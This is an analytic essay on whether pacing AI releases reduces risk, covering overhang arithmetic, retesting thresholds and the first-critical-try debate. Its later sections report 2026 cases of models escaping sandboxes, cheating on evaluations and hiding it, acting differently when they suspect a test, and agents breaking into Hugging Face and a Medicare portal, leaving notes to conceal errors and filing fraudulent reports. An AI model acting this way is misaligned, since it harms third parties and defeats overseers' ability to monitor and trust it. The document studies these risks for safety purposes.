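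Compute still matters. Researchers also need it to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms, and Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model this link and conclude that slower growth in compute would also slow the growth of time horizons. Their model assumes that AI cannot set off runaway progress through better software alone. METR ruled out extra compute as the explanation for Anthropic's recent acceleration, which is some evidence against such a close link. Limits on compute may well slow progress, but they are a poor indicator of how large any one step is.

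### The overhang argument

One objection to slowing down is that it could make later steps larger. While developers hold back, chips accumulate and researchers learn to use them better. This unused potential is called an overhang, and capability could jump when someone uses it.

Altman used this argument in *Planning for AGI and beyond*. He thought it would be safest for AGI to arrive soon and then improve slowly. He also thought an early arrival made a slow takeoff more likely because it would leave less of a compute overhang. Hadshar and Lintz tried to reconstruct the strongest case for this view, though neither fully accepts it.

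Their case depends on the idea that reaching AGI sooner could be worthwhile if it makes the takeoff longer. Like Bostrom, they suggest that safety research achieves more once very powerful systems exist, and they add that governments tend to regulate what they can already see. On this reasoning, the leading company might be right to use all available compute now, and a ban on large training runs could backfire by letting chips pile up.

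Hadshar and Lintz apply similar reasoning to releases. If one company withholds a model, another may release something similar later, and the public then faces a larger jump.

A reader's comment beneath the post argues that companies cannot choose the speed of takeoff because it depends mostly on the technology, and that companies mainly have the power to make AGI arrive sooner. One of the post's authors agreed that nobody can simply choose a slow takeoff. The commenter still finds a case for acceleration. If fast takeoff is possible and alignment is hard, acceleration might reduce the chance of survival from 1 percent to 0. If overhangs matter and alignment is only tricky, it might raise the chance from 5 to 50 percent. If the two cases are equally likely, acceleration raises the average from 3 to 25 percent. But these numbers are guesses, and nearly all the benefit comes from assuming that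 acceleration helps enormously in the second case.

Critics also accuse Altman of undermining his own argument by seeking a large expansion of the world's chip supply. Buying more chips adds to the overhang he wanted to keep small. Even without his plans, an early AGI might arrive while companies could still increase their compute many times over, leaving a large overhang.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* disputes the idea that reaching AGI early makes takeoff slower. It argues that takeoff would probably be slower if AI fully automates AI research by 2045 than if this happens much sooner. If that is right, rushing to AGI shortens the time before takeoff without slowing takeoff itself.

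### What a 12-month pause does to takeoff

Gan's model of takeoff shows how large the overhang effect could be. His equation for the speed of progress is

dF/dt = φ(F) × (xK)^½

F is again the capability of the best model, and φ(F) is how productive research is with that model's help. K is the company's compute, and x is the share it uses for capability research. The power of ½ means that four times as much compute doubles the speed of research.

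In Gan's scenario, compute doubles every six months, so it quadruples every year. Research capacity, the last term in the equation, therefore doubles every year. If it starts at 1, it is 2^(t/12) after t months.

At full speed, takeoff lasts 18 months, and research capacity grows from 1 to 2^(18/12), or 2.83. Because capacity grows exponentially, the amount of research done in any period is proportional to the increase in capacity during it. The research needed for the whole takeoff therefore corresponds to a capacity increase of 1.83.

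Now suppose the company stops capability research for the first 12 months but keeps adding compute. When it resumes, its capacity is already 2, and it must do the same amount of research as before. It finishes when capacity reaches 2 + 1.83 = 3.83, which happens after

12 × log₂(3.83) = 23.2 months

Takeoff itself then lasts only 11.2 months, and the end comes 5.2 months late. The same calculation works for a longer pause:

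| Length of pause | Length of takeoff after it | Delay to the end of takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 months | None |
| 12 months | 11.2 months | 5.2 months |
| 24 months | 6.5 months | 12.5 months |

The overhang argument is right that a pause followed by full speed makes takeoff faster. A company that releases a model every three months could release six during the original takeoff, but fewer than four during the takeoff that follows a 12-month pause, so the average step would be larger.

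In Gan's scenario, whether a pause makes people safer depends on when it begins. A 12-month pause at the start of the scenario lowers the risk of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, even if nobody learns anything from it, because the company spends less time operating its most dangerous models. A pause that begins after month 12.8 raises the risk. Both results assume that rushing a gain in capability doesn't make it more dangerous, but people who worry about overhangs fear that it does.

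The calculation also leaves out new methods discovered during the pause. Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that companies held to a limit on pretraining would spend the time finding better ways to train. If they did, they could catch up faster than the table suggests.

### Keeping the old pace with a smaller share

A company does not have to return to full speed after a pause. Before the pause, it used half of its compute for capability research. A year later it has four times as much compute, so one eighth of the new total is the same amount as half of the old one:

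½ × ¼ = ⅛

If the company starts by using one eighth of its compute for capability research and keeps that share, the amount used for that research grows just as it would have without the pause. Takeoff again lasts 18 months, and the company reaches every level of capability exactly 12 months late. The other seven eighths can go to safety research or to customers.

The share depends on how fast compute grows. If the company bought chips fast enough to double its compute every four months, it would have eight times as much after a year. The share that matches its compute at the start of the original takeoff would then be one sixteenth. Buying more chips therefore need not make the steps larger, but the company would have to limit itself to a smaller share of its compute.

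That restraint would be hard to maintain. A company that went back from one eighth to one half could immediately double its research speed, and so could any rival in the same position. Gan notes that regulators can detect large amounts of compute and distinguish training from serving customers, but find it harder to tell safety research from capability research. A company could call its work safety research and use the results to build stronger models.

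But giving up compute may slow a company less than it fears. Under Gan's equation, a company that gives up three quarters of its research compute still keeps half its speed. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* makes a similar argument about countries. Each further gain in capability takes several times more compute, so American companies could give up a large share of their compute and lose less of their lead than one might expect. China's shortage of chips would also help them keep that lead.

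### Rules for when to test again

A developer that wants to keep its steps small needs a rule for when a model has changed enough to require new safety tests. The first company frameworks used multiples of effective compute. Effective compute counts better methods as well as more computing power, so doubling a method's efficiency raises it as much as doubling the number of operations.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, required new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch improvements made after pretraining. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, also from 2023, set the threshold at a twofold increase. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from 2024, aimed for tests at every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning, the further training that follows pretraining. Anthropic lengthened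 its three-month interval to six months in 2024.

The table uses Epoch AI's estimate of a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency to work out how often these multiples would require new tests. The last column also assumes that training compute quadruples every year.

| Increase that calls for new tests | Interval with better methods alone | Interval with better methods and more compute |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold (OpenAI) | 4.6 months | 2.6 months |
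| Fourfold (Anthropic) | 9.3 months | 5.2 months |
| Sixfold (Google DeepMind) | 12 months | 6.8 months |

A rule of this kind must count from the last model that the company fully tested. Otherwise, two threefold increases would each fall below a fourfold limit, though together they make a ninefold increase. It must also count gains from reinforcement learning. An estimate of effective compute based on pretraining loss would show almost no increase from GPT-4o to o3. Rules based on elapsed time avoid this problem, but if progress doubles in speed, they allow twice as much progress in each interval.

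By 2026, Anthropic had also adopted a threshold that applies once its AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. Rodriguez explains that by then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. In August, the company said it had not reached this threshold. METR later estimated that progress had doubled in speed, which puts the company at the threshold if the whole acceleration counts, or near it if only the roughly 80 percent that METR attributes to AI counts. Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thinks the company appears to have crossed the threshold already.

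Anthropic added a waiting period in November. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make later models more capable. It also wants Congress to make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days. Safety research is exempt from Anthropic's rule, and Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety research and that outsiders cannot check whether it keeps the rule. The wait is also short, since time horizons grow by about 9 percent in 14 days at METR's current doubling time.

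OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits that would apply to every company. Developers would agree not to exceed a certain level, based on pretraining loss and other measurements, until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, consider a simple version that limits only the loss. They think it would help, but less than other ways of slowing progress, because companies could game it. For example, a company could probably build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. That model would predict ordinary text badly, so its loss could stay within the limit.

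Kaplan worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores or pursue the wrong aims. In Anthropic's own tests, its models with more pretraining showed less misaligned behaviour, though he cautions that they may also be better at recognising when they are being tested. IT之家 reports that he would rather combine tests of finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measurements of how much AI is speeding up research. He also wants outside auditors working inside the companies, and a delay before a company uses a new model to build the next one.

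## Whether safety at one scale carries over to the next

Small steps make AI safer only if the safety methods that worked on one model still work on the next. Yudkowsky and Soares expect those methods to fail at the one step where nobody could repair the failure. This is the strongest argument for thesis B, and it holds however small the steps are.

### The first critical try

Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) develops the one-shot problem that Soares had raised with Altman. Developers can test their methods only on models too weak to take over, but the methods must work on the first model strong enough to do so. Yudkowsky had called this the "first critical try" in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons why he expects alignment to fail.

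The book compares the task to launching a space probe. Engineers can test every part on the ground, but they can't reach the probe if something breaks on the way to Mars. Probes have failed even though their builders understood the physics and designed the components. AI developers understand much less about their product, because they train it instead of designing it.

When a model becomes able to resist its developers successfully, its situation changes even if the model itself hardly does. A weaker model with aims of its own gains nothing by resisting, because its developers would notice and retrain it. It may therefore behave exactly as an aligned model would until resistance could succeed. Its good behavior before that point is little evidence of how it will behave afterward, just as a bookkeeper's years of honesty with small sums are little evidence of how they would handle the whole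 treasury without an auditor.

Stronger models also have more options. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with human evolution. A taste for sweet things led our ancestors to ripe fruit, which helped keep them alive. Modern humans have the same taste and far more skill, and they have invented sweeteners that provide almost no energy. Someone watching our ancestors would have had trouble predicting this. Similarly, a model's aims might match its developers' wishes while it can do only a few things, but depart from them once it can do many.

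If this is right, more releases below the threshold can't remove the danger. Suppose there is a 40 percent chance of a serious fault that weaker models also show, and a separate 30 percent chance of one that appears only in a model able to take over. Without any learning, the chance of at least one of them at the crossing is

1 − 0.6 × 0.7 = 58 percent

If developers find and repair every fault that weaker models show, the chance falls to 30 percent, and more releases cannot lower it further. With these numbers, thesis B is still false, because the releases nearly halved the risk. Thesis B is nearly true only if most of the danger lies in faults that stay hidden until the crossing, which is what Yudkowsky and Soares believe.

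### Repairing the methods step by step

Christiano answers the argument at length in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agrees that alignment has to work on the first critical try, but not that researchers can learn nothing from experiments and failures before then. He thinks Yudkowsky often treats the two claims as one. Researchers can deliberately produce small alignment failures in models too weak to do harm and see which remedies work. They can also measure how well they understand a model's inner workings.

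Christiano's estimate of the risk of a takeover is not optimistic. He worries that nothing forces a company to solve alignment before it builds AGI. He thinks this makes the problem vastly harder for institutions but has a smaller effect on the science.

Shah and colleagues' assumption of approximate continuity strengthens the reply, because it implies that neighbouring models are very similar. Suppose a method that works on one model has a 10 percent chance of failing on the next, and that developers can repair any failure below the threshold. A developer who takes nine small steps, repairs any failure after each, and crosses the threshold on the tenth faces a 10 percent chance of failure at the crossing. A developer who covers the same distance in one jump cannot make repairs on the way, so the chance of failure is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent.

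Yudkowsky and Soares can accept this arithmetic and still reject the 10 percent figure, because developers would have measured it on steps where the model had no chance of taking over. The step across the threshold may be just as small in capability, but it gives the model that chance for the first time, so the earlier steps are a poor sample. Training a model against visible misbehaviour can also mislead developers. It may remove the cause or only teach the model to hide the misbehaviour, and the results can look the same below the threshold.

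Every model after the first critical try must also be safe. If the crossing is the first of ten steps, each with a 10 percent chance of a failure that nobody can repair, the total risk is again 65 percent. Small steps don't reduce this risk unless something makes the later ones safer.

Christiano expects aligned AI systems to help advance alignment research. If each model that proved safe halved the chance of failure at the next step, the risk over the ten steps would be about 19 percent, and more than half of it would come from crossing the threshold. Much therefore depends on whether developers can trust the first model past the threshold to help make its successors safe.

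Companies already rely on safety carrying over from one scale to the next. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in the company's current models, partly on the basis of experience with earlier ones. Its other grounds include tests of the current models and experiments with deliberately harmful training. But it lists as a limitation of its argument that capabilities and behaviour might change suddenly with scale.

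For later models, Anthropic states what has changed since the last assessment and asks whether the old argument still holds. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz finds this sensible when releases are so frequent, but fears that Anthropic will keep relying on an argument after the reasons for it no longer hold, because each change looks too small to matter and nobody adds them up. He thinks the argument mostly still holds for now. His worry applies to any method that compares each model only with the previous one, since the twentieth model may differ greatly from the first even if each is similar to the one before it.

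### Amodei on dice

Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, rejects both thesis A and thesis B. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he recalls that when he entered the field, some people imagined building AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He thought this was fundamentally wrong because people can change the risk. He argues that whether developers lose control of a model depends on how carefully they train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. He believes the right choices can make the risks very small, though never zero.

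He also calls the present the most dangerous period in AI development and wants companies to slow down now, which would make no sense if every period were equally dangerous.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this view more than he argues for it. Mowshowitz says Amodei has to believe that good operations and moderate caution are enough, because Anthropic's strategy of leading the field while setting an example makes sense only if they are. He grants that careless developers can make the risks much worse, and that safeguards solve most of the problems of today's systems, but he considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate for what is coming.

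Amodei's point shows that a die is a poor general model, since its odds are fixed and the danger depends on training and oversight. The point is a weaker objection to the first-critical-try argument, because Yudkowsky and Soares also think the danger depends on what people choose, above all on whether they build such an AI at all. They doubt that developers can tell from weaker models which choices will make a much stronger one safe.

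### Behaviour across models

Amodei would be wrong about today's models if misbehaviour rose steadily with capability, or stayed the same whatever developers did. Several tests from 2026 are relevant to this, including one concerning the sandbox, a closed computing environment that is supposed to keep a model away from everything else.

Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave its models more than 1,800 scenarios in a sandbox it had deliberately weakened. A model could solve most of them only by escaping, so a well-behaved model had to leave those tasks unsolved. Anthropic counted the scenarios in which each model used files or login credentials from outside the sandbox.

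| Model | Scenarios in which it used outside files or credentials |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

Mythos 5.2 is the most capable of the three Mythos models and escaped least often. Mowshowitz estimates from Anthropic's capability index that it is almost twice as likely as Mythos 5.1 to succeed at a given task, yet it escaped only about a seventh as often. Lack of skill doesn't explain the difference, since in a separate test Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6 percent of 1,829 known software flaws, compared with 81.3 percent for Opus 5.5.

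The gap between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 is only three or four cases in 1,800 scenarios, and chance could easily produce a larger one. But the fall from 39 to 3.1 percent is about 650 cases, far too many to be due to chance.

That drop is the best evidence here that faults can be repaired step by step. One model had a serious fault, and a stronger model released within months had much less of it. But Anthropic may have trained the later model specifically against this kind of escape. If so, the result is weaker evidence of how the model would behave in situations nobody has thought to test.

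One fault can become less common in a new model while others get worse. Mythos 5.1 escaped about half as often as Mythos 5, but Anthropic found it less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It was more likely to state something it knew to be false when instructed to.

A model can also have a fault that its overall score doesn't show. Before releasing Mythos 5 in June, Anthropic judged that the model showed little misaligned behaviour, at a level similar to the earlier Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes tests in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran the model on simulated break-ins with internet access on and its cyber safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations.

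AISI has also compared models from different companies. It ran five leading models 475 times each on cybersecurity tasks and counted an action as cheating if it broke a rule or went outside the scope of the task. According to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026), all five cheated, but the stronger models did not cheat more than the weaker ones. AISI concluded that training and alignment matter more than capability. It used another AI model to flag cheating and treats the rates as lower bounds, because that model may have missed some cases.

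Safety can differ widely between companies' models. In December the security startup Gray Swan published a test of reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports rates across 25 scenarios ranging from 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 50.9 percent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1 percent. Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, so that underlying model has matched Opus 5.5 on two quite different tests.

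Twenty-five scenarios is a small sample, and the ranking depends on what Gray Swan measures. In its test of hidden malicious instructions, two Google models were the most resistant. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3 percent of the time against Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5 percent against Gemini 4 Carbon, compared with 94.3 percent against an open model from Nvidia.

Gray Swan argues that small offences are worth studying because reward hacking is often a habit learned in training. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's warning that agents have chances to cheat many times a day, so the rate should be very close to zero. If an agent cheats at a rate of 0.8 percent per chance, the probability that it cheats at least once in 100 independent chances is 55 percent. At a rate of 4.1 percent, the probability is 98 percent.

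A model that rarely misbehaves can still be dangerous. In April, Futurism's *Anthropic Warns That "Reckless" Claude Mythos Escaped a Sandbox Environment During Testing* reported that Anthropic considered Mythos Preview both its best-aligned model so far and probably its greatest alignment-related risk. According to The Decoder, AISI similarly warned that the consequences of cheating could grow with capability even if the rate stays constant. The escape rate fell by a factor of nearly 13 between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2. If a typical escape by the later model did 13 times as much harm, the expected harm would be about the same.

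Such an exact balance would be a coincidence, though, and thesis A requires one at every scale-up. That is hard to reconcile with the results, in which capability and behaviour change by different amounts from one model to the next, and sometimes in opposite directions.

### How far the tests can be trusted

These results are relevant to thesis B only if a model's behaviour in tests predicts its behaviour elsewhere. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, quotes Anthropic's caution that calling a model "safer than its predecessor" means it scored better on tests someone built.

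Recent models often suspect that they are being tested. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test. Anthropic's figure for Mythos Preview in the spring was about 29 percent, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. The two figures come from different tests, so they don't show how fast suspicion has grown.

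A model can consider that it might be in a test without changing its behaviour. But Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic has seen its models recognise a test and behave differently in some scenarios. The company adds that the models may recognise tests more often than its researchers can detect.

An extreme case shows how much this could matter. Imagine a model that suspects a test in 96 percent of runs, behaves perfectly in all of them, and misbehaves only in some of the other 4 percent. If testers measured a misbehaviour rate of 3.1 percent, the rate in the unsuspecting runs would be

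0.031 / 0.04 ≈ 78 percent

If suspicion doesn't change the model's behavior, the rate outside the test is 3.1 percent, at least in comparable situations. The same score is consistent with both models. The calculation combines figures from two separate tests and is not an estimate for Mythos 5.2, but it shows why a falling score becomes weaker evidence as suspicion rises.

Tests can also exaggerate how badly a model behaves. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a 2025 report in which AISI criticised many tests of AI deception for relying on anecdotes, lacking control conditions and inviting overblown conclusions. In one well-known experiment, Anthropic's researchers closed off a model's other options until it resorted to blackmail. The sandbox test has a somewhat similar weakness, because ordinary work seldom consists mainly of tasks that a model can solve only by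 breaking out. A model that treats the test as a game may also show less restraint. The 39 percent for Mythos 5 may therefore overstate how often it would misbehave in everyday use, while the 3.1 percent for Mythos 5.2 may understate how often it would do so unobserved.

Monitoring models in use could answer part of this question. Developers commonly have one AI agent review the actions and written reasoning of another. However, AISI's pre-release testing indicates that several of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening. In its cheating study, models admitted wrongdoing less than half the time when asked, and some wrote hardly any reasoning at the step where they cheated.

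Anthropic's August report raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models to "low", from "very low" in February, according to ITmedia's Japanese news report *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) weighed both kinds of evidence in METR's outside review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that "low" is right, but mainly because the models' capabilities are limited. They gave much less credit to alignment training or safeguards, found the report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than it appeared.

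The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. The company redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions.

METR's reason for agreeing, limited capability, matters more to thesis B than the agreement itself. Limited capability is the one protection that every scale-up reduces, and by definition it is gone once a model crosses the threshold. Anthropic has already found that Mythos 5.2 is better than its predecessors at acting covertly, though it thinks the difference is too small to undermine its argument.

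Thesis B is too strong as a claim about all faults, because developers have greatly reduced a serious fault from one model to the next. But neither the sandbox results nor the cheating rates count against the thesis for faults that a model would conceal until it could act on them. A slower schedule reduces the danger from concealed faults only if developers use the time to find better evidence of safety than good behaviour in tests, for example by developing a reliable way to read a model's aims from its inner workings.

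## What the date of a public release can and cannot change

Postponing a public release gives developers time to gather better evidence of safety. It also delays most misuse, because people outside the company can't use a model until it comes out. But it does much less to prevent loss of control, because a model can escape its developers' control as soon as they let it act on computers, which they do during training.

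### The dangers at each stage

In reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, agents practise on tasks such as repairing software. They work inside sandboxes, but a skilled agent may find gaps in them. Training also produces the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it work. Stealing the weights is the main way outsiders could misuse a model at this stage, because they could then run it without its safeguards.

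Staff then test the model and start using it. Testers often switch off some safeguards to find the limits of what it can do. The model may have access to the company's code and computers, and few people know what it is doing.

The risk of ordinary misuse begins with a limited release, when a vetted customer might abuse the model or lose control of a password. It grows with general release, when anyone can try to get around the safeguards.

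Loss of control remains possible after release, when many more copies of the model are running. But released models usually have stronger safeguards, and far more people see what they do. So the risk of losing control is not obviously higher the day after a release than the day before.

### What OpenAI's agents did in 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face originated in training. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first sign to 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note for other agents in a system meant only for supplying software. By 26 May an agent had used the same system to reach the internet without permission. Cheating had become more common during training, and some of it had earned rewards.

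In July, OpenAI tested several models on a difficult set of hacking exercises with some of their safeguards off. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and these made up 93 percent of the exercises that agents discussed on their improvised message board. Agents went looking for answers on other companies' computers. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories (Avcioglu, *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*, 2026). METR, which investigated independently, found that about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days (Washington Examiner, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, 2026).

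The model behind most of the attack was an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so there was no release to postpone. The company's first statement, quoted in ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*, had called the model "pre-release". GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI did intend for customers, played a smaller part.

OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, 54 days after the first unauthorised internet access and three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the break-in. One of OpenAI's teams had noticed some of the activity in late May, but the people who led the response to a related outage in early July did not recognise its significance.

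The Australian case also involved an internal agent. On 19 June, OpenAI had the agent research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) says the agent lacked the safeguards that public models usually have, and ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* quotes OpenAI's statement that the breach happened during an internal evaluation. The agent saw unpublished totals and the names of internal files. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

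OpenAI had identified the breach by 12 August, while reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. It told the Australian government on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, by emailing an inbox for tips from the public.

Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI had disclosed 19 incidents by mid-October, most of them from May or June. Martin (2026) describes some of the earlier ones in *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour*. The table gives the model's status in the two break-ins and several other cases.

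| Incident | Status of the model |
|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face, July | Mainly an internal research model not meant for release; also GPT-5.6 Sol. Both were under test |
| Break-in at the Medicare portal, 19 June | Internal, under test |
| Download of 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website without permission, June | Internal |
| Payment from someone else's cryptocurrency wallet, 26 June | From the GPT-5.6 Sol family, under test |
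| Hidden notes with reminders to conceal errors from users | GPT-5.6 Sol, in development |
| Notes telling the model to disregard its own constraints | Unreleased research model, in training |
| Attempt to upload fraudulent reports on an evaluation, 6 October | In internal use as an automatic grader of other models |

Like OpenAI, Anthropic has reported such cases, saying in July that its models had hacked into three organisations during testing, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*.

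None of the incidents in the table required a public release, but they don't show that models behave worse before release than after it. OpenAI found many of them by searching its training and test records, so cases from those stages were bound to make up most of the list. The company also warned that its reports don't show how often misalignment occurs, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*.

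The incidents show that pre-release testing can itself be dangerous. In its technical report on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI concluded that the guardrails it uses for public products would have recognised the activity as unsafe. If a company postpones a release to run more tests with the safeguards off, it adds to this risk.

OpenAI therefore changed how it trained and tested its models. It locked away the research model's weights, delayed its largest reinforcement learning runs, cut off live internet access during training and evaluation, and began monitoring all of it for misalignment. Earlier, when staff found a long-running agent misbehaving, the company had paused internal use. In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, Mowshowitz praises that pause but argues that such safeguards only contain the problem, because the models will still break their restrictions to finish a task when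 they can.

### Kokotajlo's argument against secret training

Daniel Kokotajlo goes further and argues that secrecy before a release is itself dangerous. In AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, he guesses that a new frontier capability typically exists for about three to nine months before the public hears of it. At METR's current doubling time of 3.6 months, a company's best internal model would then have a time horizon 1.8 to 5.7 times as long as that of the best publicly known model.

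In February 2026, Anthropic began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to look for software flaws, according to ThreatCluster's *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and it announced the model on 7 April. That gap of about two months is slightly below his range, though the capability may have existed before Anthropic put it to this use.

Kokotajlo expects the gap to widen when a company reaches AGI. He thinks its leaders will fear a public backlash, faster competition and a government shutdown, so they will keep the system secret while using it to build stronger ones. Only a few dozen people will then be responsible for checking whether the system is aligned, and a similarly small group of company leaders and government officials will decide which of their worries to take seriously.

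He worries most about faults that a system tries to stop people from noticing and repairing. Once a system is more capable than its developers and has wide access to their computers, one such fault could cause a catastrophe. He expects hurried and largely automated development to produce at least a few of these faults, and thinks such a small group would probably miss them.

Even if the system turned out to be aligned, the same small group could use it to take over the government, or might be tempted to keep more power than it should.

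Kokotajlo used to think openness would make matters worse by intensifying the race. He now thinks rivals are already racing about as hard as they can. He also expects the Chinese government to learn through spying whatever companies hide from the American public, just as Stalin knew more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did.

He wants companies to report what their best internal models can do, publish their reasons for thinking the models safe, and give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to every model still in internal use. He estimates that these measures would put 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower into checking the models. He doesn't want companies to publish their weights.

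The events of 2026 support part of this. At OpenAI, one team's observations did not reach the people who needed them, and outsiders first heard of the Hugging Face break-in from the victim. Global News also cites a Reuters report that OpenAI knew its agents had hijacked a disused German wiki in the spring but chose not to disclose it. OpenAI's stated reason was that the hijacking was not a security incident.

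But giving ten thousand researchers access is itself a limited release, and a large one, so some misuse would start earlier. Kokotajlo accepts the earlier misuse. Whether he is right to accept it depends on how much misuse withholding access would prevent, and for how long.

### The most that a delay can buy

Suppose a company holds back a model for H months so that defenders can prepare, for example by repairing the software flaws it finds. If others offer the same capability after L months, then

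time gained ≤ the smaller of H and L

After L months, attackers can go elsewhere, and a longer hold gives defenders no further head start.

Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), calculated that the best model with downloadable weights, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. Holding back a release for one month therefore delays public access to comparable capabilities by at most a month. Holding it back for 12 months delays access by about three months for general capability and six or seven for hacking, because open-weight models catch up by then.

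Both lags are measured from the public release of the closed model. If open developers work independently, the full lag is somewhat longer because it starts before release, and a company that holds a model for two months has used up part of it by the release date. If open developers depend partly on studying released models, holding a model back slows them down too, and the limit is less strict than it appears. A closed rival could also release a similar model sooner, and how much attackers gained would then depend on the rival's safeguards.

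The leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed an open letter in 2026 about a "limited window" for strengthening cyberdefences. CBS News reports that, according to the letter, the window may last only months.

If Kokotajlo is right about secrecy, holding a model back for longer than rivals take to catch up can make things worse. In a made-up example, a capability carries a 6 percent risk of catastrophic misuse if everyone gets it at once. Each month of head start for defenders lowers that risk by 0.6 percentage points, until rivals catch up after six months. Each month without outside users also leaves faults undiscovered, which adds 0.2 points to the risk of losing control. Waiting past six months therefore only adds risk, and the same pattern holds with other numbers whenever secrecy does some harm.

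| Length of hold | Misuse | Added by secrecy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0% | 0% | 6.0% |
| 3 months | 4.2% | 0.6% | 4.8% |
| 6 months | 2.4% | 1.2% | 3.6% |
| 12 months | 2.4% | 2.4% | 4.8% |

In this case, the best delay before a public release is exactly as long as the lag. A limited release during that time may work better than withholding the system from everyone, because the first customers can look for faults while they prepare.

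### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave defenders a strong model, Mythos Preview, before it was generally available. From 7 April, Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and others used it to search important software for flaws. Help Net Security's *Anthropic: Claude Mythos identified 10,000+ software flaws* (2026) reports that they and Anthropic had found more than 10,000 serious ones by late May. Anthropic said then that no company had safeguards strong enough to release such a model to everyone.

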